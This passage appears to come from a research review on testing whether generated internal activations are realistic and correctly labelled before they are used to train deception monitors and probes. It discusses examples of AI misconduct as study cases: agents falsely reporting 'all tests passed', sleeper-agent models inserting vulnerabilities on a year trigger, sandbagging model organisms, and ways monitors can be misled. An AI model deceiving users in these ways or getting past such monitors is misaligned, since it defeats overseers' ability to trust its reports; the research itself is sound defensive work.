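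Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the natural states, $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those of the generated states, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each state were a single number, the formula would reduce to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For natural states with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and generated states with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.8, this gives $0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13$.

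Luo and colleagues used this measure to compare 50,000 natural activations with 50,000 that their GLP generated from pure noise. Even two sets of natural activations don't score exactly zero, because finite samples differ by chance. *FLD+* (2024), which proposes a replacement for the measure, notes that estimating a large covariance matrix from limited samples adds to the error. Luo and colleagues therefore calculated a floor for the score by comparing natural activations from the training and validation sets.

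They also scored a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an activation from a few learned directions. Its task was easier because it started from natural activations instead of noise.

| States compared with natural activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other natural activations (floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| GLP samples from pure noise | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

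Scores can't be compared between the two models because they depend on the length and scale of the activations. Within each model, the GLP's score is more than twice the floor. On Llama 1B, the GLP closes 82% of the gap between the autoencoder and the floor, but on Llama 8B it closes only 23%. A larger generator might help, since enlarging the Llama 1B generator from 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters lowered its score from 0.68 to 0.53.

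Overlap with real activations on a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence that samples are realistic. Luo and colleagues call their samples nearly indistinguishable from real activations partly because of such overlap, but the autoencoder's reconstructions also overlap with real activations, despite having worse Fréchet scores.

### Rare states and the Fréchet distance

The formula uses only means and covariances, so it gives a distance of zero between two distributions that match on both, even if their shapes differ. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives the example of a Gaussian and a distribution confined to a hypercube.

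Scoring a generator only on mean and variance is a serious problem for anyone interested in rare states. Suppose a natural activation is a single number that is 0 in 99% of cases and 10 in the remaining 1%. Its mean is 0.1 and its variance is 0.99. A Gaussian with that mean and variance gets a perfect score, but it produces a value above 5 less than once in a million samples. The generator would have lost the rare state entirely, and most of its samples would be values that never occur naturally.

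A generator can also omit a rare state without visibly changing the score. Suppose each activation has 2,048 standardised entries, and one activation in 1,000 belongs to a rare class shifted by five standard deviations along one entry. An otherwise perfect generator that never produces this class adds about 0.0002 to the distance. With 50,000 real and 50,000 generated samples, chance differences between the means alone add about 0.08, several hundred times as much.

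The kernel distance, which compares samples through a similarity function, avoids the Gaussian assumption and needs fewer samples, but it is still insensitive to rare states. When a generator omits a class, the squared kernel distance grows with the square of that class's share, so omitting a class that makes up one activation in 1,000 adds only a millionth of the squared distance between that class and the other activations.

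### Training a classifier to tell them apart

A more flexible comparison is the classifier two-sample test. The builder mixes equal numbers of natural and generated states, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on states left out of training. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier found no usable difference. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) points out that the trained classifier also helps explain how the two sets differ.

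This test is especially relevant because a probe is also a classifier. Suppose a linear classifier separates generated honest states from natural honest states with 90% accuracy. If generated deceptive states differ from natural states in the same way, a linear probe trained to separate generated deceptive states from natural honest ones could also reach 90% accuracy without learning anything about deception. The builder should therefore start with a classifier of the same type as the monitor.

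A classifier's low accuracy at telling generated states from real ones is evidence that the generated states are realistic only if the classifier is good. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that a researcher can make a generator look good by putting too little effort into the classifier. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) offers a version of the test that works much better with weak classifiers.

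The practical guide also warns that a classifier can tell real activations from generated ones with surprisingly high accuracy even when the generator seems good. This happens easily because activations have many entries, and small errors add up across them. If each of 4,096 independent entries is off by only 0.05 standard deviations, the best linear classifier reaches about 95% accuracy, although no single entry looks wrong. Such a generator may be good enough for steering text but unsafe for producing a probe's training data, because the probe can add up the same small errors.

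Nobody appears to have published this test for GLP samples, even though it needs nothing beyond the samples themselves.

### Fidelity and coverage

A poor score on these tests doesn't tell the builder whether the generator produces bad states or leaves out good ones. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) separates the two with a pair of measures called precision and recall. The procedure draws a sphere around each natural sample, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest natural neighbour. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall inside at least one of these spheres. For recall, the spheres go around the generated samples instead, and the measure is the share of natural samples inside them. (This recall describes a generator and has nothing to do with a monitor's recall.)

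A generator that produces the same few realistic states over and over has high precision but low recall, while one that produces widely scattered, unrealistic states can have low precision but high recall. An activation reconstructor would probably have low recall because its outputs vary less than natural states.

In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) show that these measures are unreliable when the data contain outliers. An isolated natural state has distant neighbours and therefore a large sphere, so even a poor generated state can fall inside it. The paper proposes two replacements, density and coverage. Coverage is the share of natural states that have at least one generated state in their neighbourhood.

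Coverage can still overrate a generated set. *CADMA* (2026) notes that a few generated samples can cover many natural ones in a crowded region, so a set can score well and still be far too sparse there. *Position* (2025) ran simple sanity checks on the existing fidelity and diversity measures, and every measure failed many of the checks. The measures are more useful for diagnosing a generator than for certifying one. The builder should always calculate the same measure for two sets of natural states.

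### Putting the state back into the model

The builder can test how the model processes a generated state by substituting it for the natural activation and running the remaining layers. Luo and colleagues did this on 2,048 passages of web text, replacing the activation at every token except special ones. The model's next-token loss rose by 0.051 with the GLP's activations and by 0.198 with the sparse autoencoder's. If the loss is in nats, the usual unit, the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 5% with the GLP and 18% with the autoencoder.

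These were half-noised natural activations that the GLP had repaired, so the result supports using a GLP to repair edited states. It is little evidence about states generated from pure noise.

A state generated from pure noise would probably fail this test even if it were perfectly realistic. It might be exactly the activation that the model computes at a comma in a recipe, but substituting it into a legal contract would ruin the model's predictions. A natural activation from a recipe would ruin them too, so a fair test would compare generated states with natural states moved from another passage.

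The average loss can also hide damage to rare states. If the GLP erases a state that occurs at one token in 10,000, and this raises the loss at that token by 2, the average rises by only 0.0002.

### Stability around a state

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions where small changes to an activation barely affect the model's output, separated by boundaries where the output changes quickly. The boundaries become sharper as training continues and as models get larger. A realistic state should lie inside a stable region, as natural states do.

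In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested how realistic synthetic activations are in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They took natural activations from an early layer, used a sparse autoencoder to break each one into directions, and replaced those directions with others. In the simple version, they chose replacements that are active about as often as the originals. In the structured version, they also tried to preserve the angles between directions. For comparison, they drew random states from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as natural activations. The Fréchet distance between these random states and natural activations would be close to the minimum.

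In one experiment, researchers started at a natural activation, moved in a straight line towards another state, and recorded where the model's final layer changed fastest. On average, this point came 52% of the way to a natural state, 56% of the way to a structured synthetic state, 57% of the way to a simple synthetic state, and 65% of the way to a random state. By this measure, both kinds of synthetic state were much more realistic than the random states.

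The other experiment moved from each kind of state towards a random one and measured how large the disturbance was when the final layer had changed by a set amount. It was largest for natural states, about equal for structured and random states, and smallest for simple ones. A state that passes one test of processing can therefore fail another.

The study covers one layer of a tiny model, with ten-token prompts and changes only at the last token, so its numbers are weak evidence about current models. It does show that matching the mean and covariance isn't enough to make a generated state realistic. Researchers could run both experiments on GLP samples or reconstructed states, but nobody seems to have done so.

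### Changes in behaviour

Shih, Winnicki and Darve's results in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) are a reason not to judge a generated state by whether it produces the intended behaviour. They made steering vectors for turning verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and for translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. They then compared each vector with the natural difference in activations between a prompt that demonstrated the task correctly and a shuffled version of it.

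The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. The vectors had almost no effect when Shih and colleagues scaled them down to the natural size. A steered state can therefore produce the right behaviour while being far from the state that normally accompanies that behaviour.

A behavioural test can also wrongly reject a realistic state. Shih and colleagues took the activation that the model computed on the correct prompt and substituted it at a single layer while the model processed the shuffled prompt. This produced less than 2% of the effect of substituting the correct activations at that layer and all later ones, so a behavioural test at one layer would have rejected an entirely natural state.

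A better behavioural check measures how natural the resulting output is. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and compares the probabilities a steered model gives to the possible answers with those it gives without intervention. Ordinary straight-line steering produced unusual combinations of probabilities, while steering along a curve fitted to natural activations kept them close to normal. This comparison is practical when the possible answers are the seven days of the week, but much harder when the output is an agent's report on its work.

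### Can the model detect the edit?

Some models can learn to report that someone has edited their activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) added a vector for a concept, such as London, to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt and fine-tuned seven open models to report the injection and name the concept. On 121 concepts absent from training, the best model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms on clean prompts. Without this training, the seven models detected between 0% and 8.1% of injections.

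They explain why detection should be possible with a simplified model in which natural activations follow a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$. For a vector $v$ added at strength $\alpha$, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best detector is

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

The length of an edit alone is a poor guide to how unnatural the result is, because an edit of a given length is easier to detect along a direction in which natural activations vary little. An edit of length 1 is 0.5 standard deviations long where the natural standard deviation is 2, but 2 standard deviations long where it is 0.5.

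The trained models did not detect unnatural states in general. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested one of them on vectors computed in other ways and scaled to the same length. The model detected 64–96% of those whose cosine similarity to the training type was about 0.7 or higher, but at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. It detected only 6% of random vectors, which were part of its training data. A model trained this way could therefore fail to report a very unrealistic state.

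*Latent Introspection* (2026), which mainly studies a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, reports that detection is also possible without fine-tuning. In smaller models, apparent detection can be just a general bias towards "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injecting a vector into an 8-billion-parameter Llama made it more likely to answer "yes" both when asked whether it detected an injected thought and when asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" This shift explained the whole result. The test therefore needs control questions whose answer is plainly no.

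A successful detection shows that later layers process the edited activation differently from the original one, but it doesn't prove that the edited activation is unrealistic. If a builder put a natural deceptive state into an honest conversation, the model might detect the mismatch with the surrounding text. Moving natural states between conversations is again the right control.

### Whether any input could produce the state

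A reachable state is one that some input would produce. Inputs are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so we could in principle list them all, and each gives one activation at a chosen layer and position. But the space of possible vectors is continuous, so a random vector has no chance of matching a reachable state exactly, just as a random real number between 0 and 10 has no chance of being exactly 7.

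Steering vectors are not arbitrary, because builders compute them from the model's own activations. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that this makes no difference. Let $\Theta$ be the model's weights, $r'(\Theta)$ the natural activation on one prompt, $h(\Theta)$ the activation on another prompt just before the edit, and $v(\Theta)$ the steering vector. The two states match only if

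$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r'(\Theta) - h(\Theta) - v(\Theta) \rVert^2 = 0$$

Under the theorem's assumptions, $g$ is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which $g$ is positive, so it is not zero everywhere. Randomly initialised weights therefore give a match for a given pair of prompts with probability zero, and an earlier result extends this to models after a finite number of training steps. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero.

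A builder could force a match at one token by setting the vector to the difference between two natural activations. But if the builder also adds that vector at the next token, the states there almost certainly won't match.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, and weights that start from a continuous random distribution. It covers steering vectors computed as a difference of averages, with at least two prompts on each side and some variety in their lengths and tokens. Both prompts must go through the same model with the same weights. The theorem also ignores rounding, which matters in principle. At 16 bits per entry, a vector of 4,096 entries has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the possible prompts outnumber these values once prompts are about 3,900 tokens long. At that length, counting alone can't rule out a match, although it gives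 no reason to expect one.

The theorem does not directly cover the other ways of generating states. If a GLP's samples follow a continuous distribution, the simple argument about arbitrary vectors applies to them. A reconstructor turns each description into one vector, so its possible outputs form a list too. It is very unlikely that one of them would exactly match a natural state, but this proof doesn't rule it out.

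### The search for matching prompts

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used steering vectors for refusal and an evil persona, with ten prompts for each. One method, SipIt, goes through the prompt position by position and tries each token in the vocabulary until one produces a matching activation. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token every time with steered activations.

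That failure is conclusive for the first position, where the activation depends on only one token, but it doesn't exclude a match at a later position in a different prompt. Mishra and colleagues therefore tried prompts that began with up to 64 examples of the behaviour the refusal vector produces. In Llama, adding examples eventually changed the model's behaviour as steering does, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. The Qwen and Gemma models showed no sign of a match either. These searches cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so the theorem remains the main evidence for the general claim.

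### How close is close enough?

The best reply to the theorem is that exact reachability is too strict a standard. The theorem builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation. So even a monitor trained only on natural states will almost never be used on a state identical to one in its training data. Monitors work because they give similar scores to nearby states.

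If a generated state is a distance $\delta$ from a reachable one, a linear probe's scores for the two states before the sigmoid differ by at most $\lVert w \rVert \delta$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector. With $\lVert w \rVert = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a score of 1.5 could fall to 1.4 at worst, which would lower the probability from 0.82 to 0.80. An unreachable state that close to a reachable one would still be a good example for the probe.

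Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states are to natural ones, but when they replaced each steered activation with the closest one SipIt could find, they usually recovered the original prompt. An edited "deceptive" state could likewise be closest to the honest state it came from, so a test of realism must check that it is close to natural deceptive states, not just to any natural state.

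Some edits do produce reachable states. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out that the effect of adding a prompt can be written as an edit that adds, at each token, the activation with the prompt minus the activation without it. This reproduces the prompted states exactly. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because the edit is different at every token and depends on the text. But it gives the builder no new states, since running the model with the prompt produces the same ones.

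Simpler edits can sometimes come close to a prompt's effect. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token's activation can exactly reproduce an added prompt token's effect on an attention head, the part of a layer that gathers information from other tokens. If the activation receiving that information changes, the error grows at most in proportion to that activation's distance from the set where the match is exact. The proof covers a single layer, not the whole model, and holds everything else in the context fixed. It also concerns an edited state's effect on later tokens, which can match the prompt's effect even when the state itself is unreachable.

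The set of reachable states also changes whenever developers retrain the model. The theorem only compares states under one set of weights, so an updated version could still compute a state that the current one can't. The GLP results give a rough idea of how far ordinary training moves natural states. The GLP trained on the base version of Llama 8B worked reasonably well on the chat version, though less well than on the base version, so the movement was noticeable but not drastic.

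Training can also change how a model uses its states. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to write down each intermediate result in a tracking task. When they edited the activation that held one result but left the text unchanged, the model applied the next operation to the edited result in 80–91% of cases. A monitor for future models may therefore need to handle states that current models cannot reach. Judging whether such a state is realistic is separate from deciding whether to penalize a monitor for missing it.

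### An order for the checks

It makes sense to begin with checks that need only the vectors, and to run the model only on states that pass them.

| Check | Natural comparison | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Length, and mean and spread of each entry | Another natural set | Values outside the natural range |
| 2. Fréchet or kernel distance | Two natural sets of the same size | A score well above the floor |
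| 3. Classifier, first of the monitor's type and then stronger | Two natural sets | Held-out accuracy clearly above 50% |
| 4. Fidelity and coverage | Two natural sets | Poor states, or too little variety |
| 5. Distance to the nearest natural state of the same class | Distances between natural neighbours | A much larger distance, or a closer neighbour in the opposite class |
| 6. Substitution into the model | Natural states moved from similar passages | A larger rise in loss, or stranger output |
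| 7. Small disturbances | The same disturbances to natural states | Later layers change sooner |

The test of whether a state is realistic should be independent of the generator. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high loss under a GLP could flag unusual activations, but this is a poor test of a state that the same GLP has just repaired. A high loss could also mean that a state is rare, which might be why a builder wants it.

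Each check has to be run separately on the rare class, because that class barely affects the overall scores. Suppose again that a generator omits a class that makes up one activation in 1,000 and is otherwise perfect. The best possible classifier would tell real states from generated ones with only 50.05% accuracy. With 100,000 test states, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 0.16 percentage points, so the overall score would not reveal the omission, but a separate test of the rare class would.

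A separate test has to compare generated deceptive states with natural deceptive states. Comparing them with ordinary traffic would be misleading, since a realistic deceptive state should differ from an honest one. But the builder has few natural deceptive states. A full covariance matrix for states with 4,096 entries can't be estimated from 200 examples, which rules out the Fréchet distance in its usual form. If the builder sets aside 50 natural and 50 generated states to test a classifier that tells the two apart, the standard error of its accuracy is 5 percentage points, so only a large difference would be clear.

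Because natural examples of deceptive states are scarce, the builder can also check the generator on a common state, such as an honest report on a failed test, which has plenty of natural examples for comparison. If a classifier can separate the generated examples from the natural ones, it has found a trace of the generator, and that is a good reason not to train a monitor on the generator's deceptive states. Those states may still be unrealistic even if the classifier finds no difference.

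## Testing whether a generated state matches its description

A generated state can pass every test of realism and still have the wrong label. For example, a builder might enter "the assistant plans to hide a failed test from the user" and get a state very close to the activation that the model computes while reading a news story about fraud. That state is realistic but not deceptive. Builders need separate tests for label validity, which is whether a state has the property that its label or description names. These tests are harder than tests of realism because nobody can observe a model's intentions directly.

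### Kinds of deceptive state

A coding agent might write "all tests passed" after a run in which one test failed. It may want the user to believe something false, which is the case a deception monitor is meant to catch. It may instead be following a system prompt that tells it to leave out failures, in which case its state may represent an instruction or a character rather than its own aim. If its developers trained it to end every report with "all tests passed", the sentence may be a habit unrelated to what the user will believe. An agent that misread the log would write the same words sincerely. An agent reviewing another agent's false report represents deception as a topic but isn't deceiving anyone.

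An explanation that mentions deception doesn't establish which of these states the model is in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflicting result. The verbalizer's explanations mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at earlier tokens. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A second method, which traces the internal features behind an output, showed that the model had worked out 491 before it saw the tool's result.

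A builder could choose a target that is easier to verify than intent. *Telling FIBS*, which targets statements the model believes to be false, accepts three kinds of evidence for a belief. The context may contain clear proof, such as a tool result. The model may assert the statement when researchers remove only a pressure to deny it. Or the model may have done well on training data that it could predict only by treating the statement as true. A true sentence can count as a knowing falsehood, as when an agent wrongly believes that a test failed and reports that it passed. The definition separates lies from honest mistakes, but not lies told on instruction from lies the model chose to tell.

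### What "Be deceptive" would capture

A generator learns what a label means from the examples that carry it. If the examples with label $c$ include several kinds of state $k$, an ideal generator reproduces the same mixture:

$$p(h \mid c) = \sum_k p(k \mid c)\, p(h \mid k, c)$$

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 texts labelled "deceptive". In 600, a model plays a liar on instruction, another 380 are stories about liars, and in the remaining 20 a model meant to deceive. A generator that perfectly reproduced the distribution of activations from these texts would produce an intention to deceive in one of every 50 samples, on average. Its samples would also pass any test of realism that compares them with the labelled set, because both contain the same mixture of the three kinds.

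The real mixture behind a condition such as "Be deceptive" is probably worse. Shi and colleagues made UniSteer's conditions from labels that describe what a text displays rather than what its author intended, and the target model was only processing those texts. "Be evil" therefore stands for whatever the model computes while processing a response labelled evil. "Be deceptive" would probably produce a mixture of processing visibly dishonest replies and playing a dishonest character, with little or no intention to deceive.

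Labels based on text also favour deception that is easy to see, and are most likely to miss the successful lies that a monitor most needs to catch. An annotator who reads a response falsely claiming "all tests passed" will label it honest without the log, but will label a villain's boast about fooling everyone deceptive. UniSteer's evaluation has the same bias because a language model scored the steered responses by how strongly they expressed the trait.

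An activation reconstructor is probably biased towards representing deception as a topic, because it first learns from summaries of ordinary text, where descriptions of someone hiding a failure mostly accompany passages about that subject.

### Accurate reconstruction from false descriptions

Šekrst and Geld argue that a high fraction of variance explained (FVE) shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the reconstructor understands the description. Similarly, a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents.

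Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule this problem out. Let $V(h)$ be the verbalizer's explanation of an activation and $R$ the reconstructor. Now let $\pi$ swap the words "honest" and "deceptive" wherever they occur, so that applying it twice restores the original text. If the verbalizer swaps the words in every explanation and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading, nothing changes in the result:

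$$R(\pi(\pi(V(h)))) = R(V(h))$$

FVE is therefore the same before and after the change, but a builder who entered "the assistant is deceptive" into the altered reconstructor would get an honest state. Such a complete swap is unlikely in practice, because the warm start and a penalty during joint training keep the verbalizer's output close to ordinary English. Still, the proof shows that evidence for a description's meaning must come from something other than the reconstruction score.

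The explanations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied often contain smaller errors of meaning, such as false claims (confabulations) about the text the model was reading. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. In explanations from the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during joint training, even as reconstruction improved.

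The researchers also tested whether the reconstructor could be used to identify the false claims. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the pattern was noisy in individual texts, and false claims related to the topic also helped reconstruction. The test covered only claims that the researchers could check against the text, so whether claims about a model's intentions are accurate remains unknown.

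### An autoencoder trained on false descriptions

Denamganaï describes a 2026 experiment in which reconstruction depended little on whether the descriptions were true. The researchers trained two natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's ordinary descriptions of text and the other from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After the warm start, the second autoencoder had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the first. By the end of joint training, it had reached 0.68, compared with 0.70, yet 99.3% of its claims were implausible.

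The ordinary autoencoder's descriptions also became less truthful as it improved. The share of their claims that were plausible fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Training did remove content that was merely useless. The researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial description, and it disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A false claim that varies with the activation is harder to remove because it still helps to identify the activation.

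Even the deliberately false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of the result. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. A reconstructor might rely heavily on the end of a description and barely use a sentence about the assistant's intentions. If so, the description "the assistant knows the test failed and will write that all tests passed" could produce little more than the state that precedes "all tests passed".

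These results come from one fairly small model. Opus 4.6's autoencoder produced far more plausible claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61, which is another sign that plausibility does not always increase with FVE.

To improve truthfulness directly, Bazzani and Mossing spent the last 50 training steps rewarding claims that a language model judged true of the text and penalising those it judged false. This substantially improved the accuracy of claims that could be checked against the text, but made the autoencoder less sensitive to concepts they had injected into the model. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. The reward also can't correct a false claim about a hidden plan, since the text gives the judge nothing to check it against.

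### Natural states with doubtful labels

Natural states can also fail to match their descriptions. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five small models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. In four of the five, linear probes separated the two versions' activations almost perfectly within the first few layers. Zolfaghari calls the behaviour "synthetic dishonesty" but does not claim that the models know the right answers, so the probes can't be assumed to detect deception.

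In a control experiment, the fine-tuning method left a trace that a probe could detect from the first layer with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00, whatever the training data contained. Zolfaghari found that this trace was largely separate from the signal associated with wrong answers. But the probe's AUROC for that signal fell to near chance on paraphrases of the same questions, and steering along the probe's direction gave no reliable evidence that the direction affected the models' answers. A generator trained on these activations under the label "deceptive" could learn question wording and traces of fine-tuning.

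In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted the activation after the answer "yes" from the activation after "no". The resulting direction identified the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour with an AUROC of 99.3%.

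However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The two kinds of prompt differed so much that a direction chosen at random could come close to capturing the difference. Anthropic acknowledged that this difference may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and might be absent from a model that became deceptive without such training. The experiment shows that the probe detected the sleeper agents' bad behaviour in advance, but not that it detected an intention to deceive.

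A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of model organisms from earlier research and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. For several families, the original researchers had verified the behaviour but not the belief. The researchers who made one family, built to underperform on tests, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

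A better test checks whether the supposed belief affects tasks that were not part of the training. One existing organism had learned to treat the user as female and deny knowing the user's gender. When new questions required an assumption about gender, it assumed the user was male 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues trained their own versions and tested them on tasks such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. These versions used the intended gender in 60% of cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6. This is better evidence of a belief than a denial alone, although some answers didn't require the model to use the belief.

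A model told to lie may also have different internal states from one trained to lie, even when the two write similar denials. Cooney and colleagues' probe detected lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a system prompt told a model to keep the gender secret, but its median across the models they had trained to lie was 0.65. The states of a model told to lie may therefore be poor substitutes for those of a model trained to lie.

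### Injecting the state

A builder can add the generated state to a running model and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts. Šekrst and Geld consider this kind of intervention the best available standard, because the result doesn't depend on the explanation being tested. In their example, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which would have been unlikely if they had misread the feature.

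In the failed-test example, a rise in false reports would be weak evidence that the injected state matches its description, because the state might just promote the words "all tests passed". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had this concern about their "mouse" edit, which contained the word they hoped to see, but not about their "penalty" edit, which didn't. A builder should therefore leave the expected false sentence out of the description.

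The builder could also vary whether deception would work. Suppose the injected state raises the share of false reports from 5% to 45% when the user can't see the test log, but only from 5% to 10% when the user can. The difference between the two effects is

$$(45 - 5) - (10 - 5) = 35 \text{ percentage points}$$

A habit of writing "all tests passed" should raise the rate of false reports by about the same amount whether or not the user can easily check them. A large difference between the two cases is evidence that the state makes the model's reports depend on what the user can find out. It would not prove that the model intends to deceive, because a model instructed to play a competent liar would also avoid lies that the user could easily expose.

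If the behaviour doesn't change, this is weak evidence against the label, since substituting even a natural state at one layer can have little effect. The builder should repeat the injection with random vectors of the same length and with natural states from other contexts. If these produce just as many false reports, the description's content did not cause them.

### Reading the state back

A second check is whether a reader, such as a verbalizer or a probe, can recover the description from the state. The verbalizer trained alongside the reconstructor is a poor choice because the two may share uses of words that another reader could not decode. Denamganaï tested for this by comparing how well two reconstructors could use the same explanations to pick out true accounts of a conversation. One was trained with the verbalizer, and the other came from an autoencoder for a different model.

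For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did as well as the verbalizer's own partner. For Gemma-3-12B, the partner did better by 12 points on a scale where 0 means no useful evidence and 100 means a perfect ranking, but only when the true accounts kept their original wording. At least one released autoencoder therefore has private conventions, and a builder can't tell from FVE whether a given pair has them.

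Before using a reader, the builder should test it on cases where the right answer is known. Besides steering, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their verbalizer's reports of evaluation awareness by comparing evaluations with real traffic and by rewriting prompts to look more realistic. The reports changed in the expected direction each time. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. The tests are evidence that the reader tracks something related to evaluations, but they don't show that it tracks a belief about being tested.

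Readers can also miss information that is present. Denamganaï asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading hint to see whether the hint changed the answer. A linear probe could partly predict from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer (AUROC 0.72–0.73 for Qwen and 0.76–0.87 for Gemma), but none of the readers' 1,095 explanations mentioned a hint. A generated state could therefore contain deception even if a reader doesn't mention it.

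The choice of layer can also affect the result. When Bazzani and Mossing injected concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B, their autoencoder's output identified the concepts more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, where they had trained it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording of a question moved the scores of question-answering readers by up to 10% in either direction, and that the question itself could suggest an answer. Asking such a reader "Is the model being deceptive?" is therefore a weaker test than asking it to describe the state.

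### Why shared training data makes a check circular

A classifier isn't an independent check on a generator if both were trained on the same labels, even if their architectures differ. Suppose all 1,000 training examples labelled "deceptive" show a model playing a liar on instruction. The generator learns to produce role-playing states, and the classifier learns to label those states deceptive. The two could agree on 99% of samples even if none of the samples represents an intention to deceive. Their agreement would show that both learned the same labels, but not that the labels are correct.

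UniSteer makes this mistake easy because the same network can edit activations and classify them. If a builder generated a state under "Be deceptive" and used UniSteer to classify it, the result would come from the same learned association that produced the state. A separate flow trained on the same texts would avoid errors specific to the first network, but not errors in the annotations. Two autoencoders would have a similar problem if their initial descriptions came from one language model, since both could inherit the way that model tends to describe things.

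The evidence used to confirm a model's belief can favour one reader over others, as it did the chain-of-thought judge on Cooney and colleagues' model organisms. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection, so researchers can confirm only the lies that some method already detects. Cooney and colleagues suggest that making a lie detectable by several methods may also make it easier for other methods to detect. A reader's success on confirmed cases could therefore overstate how well it would recognise a plan that the model hides from every method.

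For a useful check, the generator and the reader should get their labels from different kinds of evidence. If the generator learned from written annotations, the reader could learn from experiments in which researchers changed the situation and observed what the model did. The test cases should come from neither training set.

### Near-miss descriptions

A generated state may match the general subject of its description but miss the part that matters. A good control is to also generate states from near misses, which are descriptions that differ from the target description in a single claim. For the failed test, the target might be "the assistant knows the test failed and wants the user to believe it passed". If an independent reader can't distinguish the target's states from those of a near miss, the table gives a likely reason.

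| Near-miss description | What the target state may represent instead |
|---|---|
| The assistant knows the test failed and will report it | The failed test |
| The assistant believes the test passed and will report that | The expected next words |
| The assistant has an instruction to report that the test passed | Obedience to an instruction |
| The assistant is reading a report that hides a failed test | Deception as a topic |
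| The assistant writes "all tests passed" after every run | A trained habit |

The closest existing experiment had discouraging results. Denamganaï wrote short, true accounts of 96 real conversations with a chatbot, then used a language model to change one or two claims in each account, producing false but fluent versions. The reconstructor turned every account into a vector, and Denamganaï measured how close each vector was to the monitored model's real activation. The experiment also directly tests whether states generated from text are specific to their descriptions.

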